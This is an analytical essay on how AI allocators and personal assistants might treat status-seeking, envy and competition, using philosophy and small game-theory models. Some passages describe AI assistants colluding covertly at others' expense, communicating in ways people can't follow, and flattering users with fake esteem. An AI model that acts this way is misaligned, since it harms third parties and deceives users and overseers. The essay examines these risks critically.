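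A student who wants the last place at a selective school is a different case, because the place could get her a better job. She would rather her rivals were badly prepared, but only because they are competing for the same place, and she would be glad to see them do well elsewhere. Removing envy would therefore barely change the competition for school places. Dworkin's rule would not change it either, since it counts even the preference of a white applicant who supports segregation only to improve his own chances. An AI system needs other reasons to reject segregation, such as the harm to the people the school turns away.

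The pleasure of winning a game is harder to classify, because it depends on somebody else losing. If the system gave no weight to that pleasure, it would undervalue chess, football and most other sports. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which machines can do everything better than people. He suggests that games could still give people a purpose, because players adopt goals they have to reach by their own efforts. Contests might then be among the best things left to do.

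A chess player has agreed to compete and would rather risk losing than not play, but Bob never agreed to compete with his neighbours over whose house is bigger. It therefore makes sense to exclude only the wish that someone else be worse off, and only when that person has not agreed to compete. This rule excludes the Bangladeshi farmer's satisfaction but not the chess player's.

If the system ignores Alice's wish to see Bob brought down, she is still distressed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that stated preferences are usually evidence of what we care about rather than the thing itself. If Alice keeps asking for Bob's garden to be smaller, the system might learn that she feels looked down on and find a way to help her without making Bob worse off. Russell also hopes that dealing with altruistic machines every day may make people less envious, but nobody has tested this.

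### Charging people for the harm

Another approach is to let people pursue rank but charge them for the harm it does to others. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) describes the goal of social alignment as making AI systems account for externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. Frank's tax on spending is a policy of this kind. Someone who badly wants the tallest house in town could still build it, and the system would not have to find out whether she wants it for the status or for the view.

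Deciding what counts as harm is difficult. Suppose Bob cares about Alice (C = 0.2) but is also envious (E + P = 0.4). Each unit of well-being that Alice gains lowers his utility by 0.2, so a charge for the full harm would take 0.2 from her for every unit, even if she gained it by recovering from an illness. The more envious her neighbours were, the larger her charge would be, so the policy would give weight to the envy that Harsanyi wanted to exclude.

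The system could avoid this by charging Alice only for harms that Bob would suffer even if he felt no envy. If Alice's new house takes the sunlight from his garden, she should pay. She should also pay if her spending on exam coaching means that his daughter needs coaching too. But if he just hates to see her in a bigger house, she should owe him nothing.

### More things to be good at

Robert Nozick thought comparison is hard to avoid because people use it to judge how good they are at things. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can make 15 out of 150 basketball shots. Everyone else can make only one, so he thinks he is very good until a professional star arrives. If self-esteem works like this, equal wealth would not stop people from competing, because they would compare their looks or wit instead.

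Nozick suggested that a society could avoid large differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about which things are worth being good at. Each person would then be more likely to find something she does well that some others value. An AI that knew people's talents could help, for example by introducing a retired bus driver to a choir that needs a bass or to a club that restores steam engines.

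Suppose a person needs to be in the top tenth at something to feel good about herself. If everyone competes at one thing, 10% of people succeed. If there are several things, and being good at one is unrelated to being good at the others, the share who succeed at one or more of them is

1 − 0.9^(number of things)

If people are ranked on five unrelated things, about 41% will be in the top tenth on at least one. With ten things the share rises to 65%, and with twenty to 88%. The real figures would be lower, because people who are good at one thing are often good at others. Still, adding more things to be ranked on is the only one of these approaches that lets more people get what they want from rank without anyone giving up resources.

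Giving people other ways to excel works only if they value the esteem these bring. A man who most wants to be the richest person in town may find little consolation in being the best bass in his choir. An AI could also fake esteem by telling every user that she is the wittiest person it has talked to, or by filling her club with simulated admirers. Nozick would not have accepted this, since he also argued that people want more from life than convincing illusions of success.

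### An assistant that serves one person

A system that allocates resources for everyone can at least try to be impartial, but an assistant that works for one person will probably take her side. Russell illustrates why with Harriet, who comes home hungry and asks her robot for dinner. The robot replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell concludes that a robot must have some loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to how much she paid for it.

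By late 2026, companies were already selling personal assistants that can make purchases for their users.

An assistant can help Alice get ahead without helping her harm Bob. It could improve her job application but refuse to post false reviews of his bakery. Even if assistants refuse every spiteful request, though, they can leave people worse off by competing with one another. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that agents searching on people's behalf will cause enough congestion to erase the gains from easier searching. If an assistant can apply for 500 flats as easily as for five, every landlord may receive thousands of applications, and no tenant will be any closer to getting a flat.

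Bidding can have a similar effect. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last flat near a good school, and each would gain $10,000 from getting it at the asking price. Their assistants can either offer the asking price or add $3,000. The higher offer wins, a coin toss settles a tie, and only the winner pays. On average, Alice and Bob gain:

| | Bob's assistant holds | Bob's assistant raises |
|---|---|---|
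| Alice's assistant holds | $5,000 each | Alice $0, Bob $7,000 |
| Alice's assistant raises | Alice $7,000, Bob $0 | $3,500 each |

If Bob's assistant holds, Alice's gets her $7,000 by raising and $5,000 by holding. If Bob's assistant raises, hers gets her $3,500 by raising and nothing by holding. So her assistant should raise in either case, and so should Bob's. This is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, and Alice and Bob end up with $3,500 each when they could have had $5,000 each if both assistants had held.

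Envy and pride make the dilemma worse. Suppose the winner gets an extra $2,000 worth of pleasure from having what the other lacks, and the loser suffers by the same amount. When both assistants do the same thing, each person is as likely to win as to lose, so the average gains don't change, and neither does the value of an agreement to hold. But raising alone is now worth $9,000, so the gain from breaking that agreement doubles from $2,000 to $4,000.

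### When assistants could agree to stop

The assistants could keep an agreement if they expected to meet again. Suppose each one holds for as long as the other does, and raises in every later contest if the other ever breaks the agreement. Breaking it gains $2,000 now but costs $1,500 in each later contest. If p is the chance that there will be another contest each time, keeping the agreement pays when

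1,500 × p / (1 − p) ≥ 2,000

This requires p to be at least 57%, or 73% with the envy described above. Alice and Bob will probably never compete for a flat again, but assistants from the same two companies might bid against each other thousands of times a day. The assistants could also make binding promises, but they can use the ability to commit aggressively too. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites Thomas Schelling's insight that people can gain an advantage by delegating their bargaining to someone with different incentives. Alice might prefer an assistant with a reputation for never backing down.

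An agreement between the assistants not to raise their offers for the flat would be collusion, which *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. Alice and Bob would gain $1,500 each, and the landlord would lose $3,000. The total gain is $10,000 either way, so the agreement would only move money from the landlord to Alice and Bob.

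Suppose instead that Alice and Bob want the same school place for their daughters. The place is worth $10,000 to each family, and each can spend $3,000 on exam coaching. If both buy coaching, each family gains only $2,000 on average, compared with $5,000 if neither does. An agreement to skip the coaching would save $6,000 worth of tutors' time without changing either girl's chances. The tutors would lose customers, but they could teach something more useful.

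This second agreement is much easier to defend, as long as the coaching only helps a girl outscore her rival. If it also teaches her mathematics she will need as an engineer, stopping it could harm people who later depend on her work. Assistants should therefore make such agreements openly, so that outsiders can object. *Agentic Copyright* warns that AI systems may communicate in ways people can't follow, which would make collusion hard even to notice.

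Private agreements are also unlikely to hold among many competitors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Collusion raised prices by 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Agents built on very different algorithms could not sustain collusion. These results suggest that thousands of families could not rely on their assistants to end a coaching race. The school could end it by choosing at random among applicants above a certain standard. A system that allocates for everyone could propose such a rule, and people could accept it without trusting one another's assistants.

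### Whether abundance makes restraint easier

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that AI could make restraint attractive even to large rival groups. If AI can multiply the world's resources, each group has far more to gain from sharing in the growth than from fighting over what already exists. Drexler calls this outcome Paretotopia, after the Pareto improvement, which is economists' term for a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

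Suppose two groups each have half of today's resources. One could seize 90% of the total, but the fight would prevent any growth. If they cooperated instead, each would have half of a total a thousand times as large. With log utility, seizing 90% adds ln 1.8, or about 0.6, to a group's utility, while cooperating adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

Concern for rank weakens this argument, because growth that both groups share leaves neither ahead. Suppose each group also gets

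β × ln (its own resources / the other group's resources)

where β (beta) measures how much it cares about rank. Seizing 90% would make the group nine times as rich as its rival and add another 2.2 × β. With β = 0.8, close to the Costa Rican students' estimate, seizing is worth about 2.3 in total, which is still far less than 6.9. Fighting looks better only if β is above about 2.9.

The result is very different if the benefit of resources has a ceiling. With η = 2, and each group's resources today set to 1, utility from resources is −1/x. Seizing 90% then adds 0.44, and cooperating adds just under 1, because the thousandfold growth can't raise utility above its ceiling of 0. Fighting then looks better when β is above about 0.25. So if people's material wants satiate, an AI will find it harder to use offers of more goods to persuade them to give up a fight over rank.
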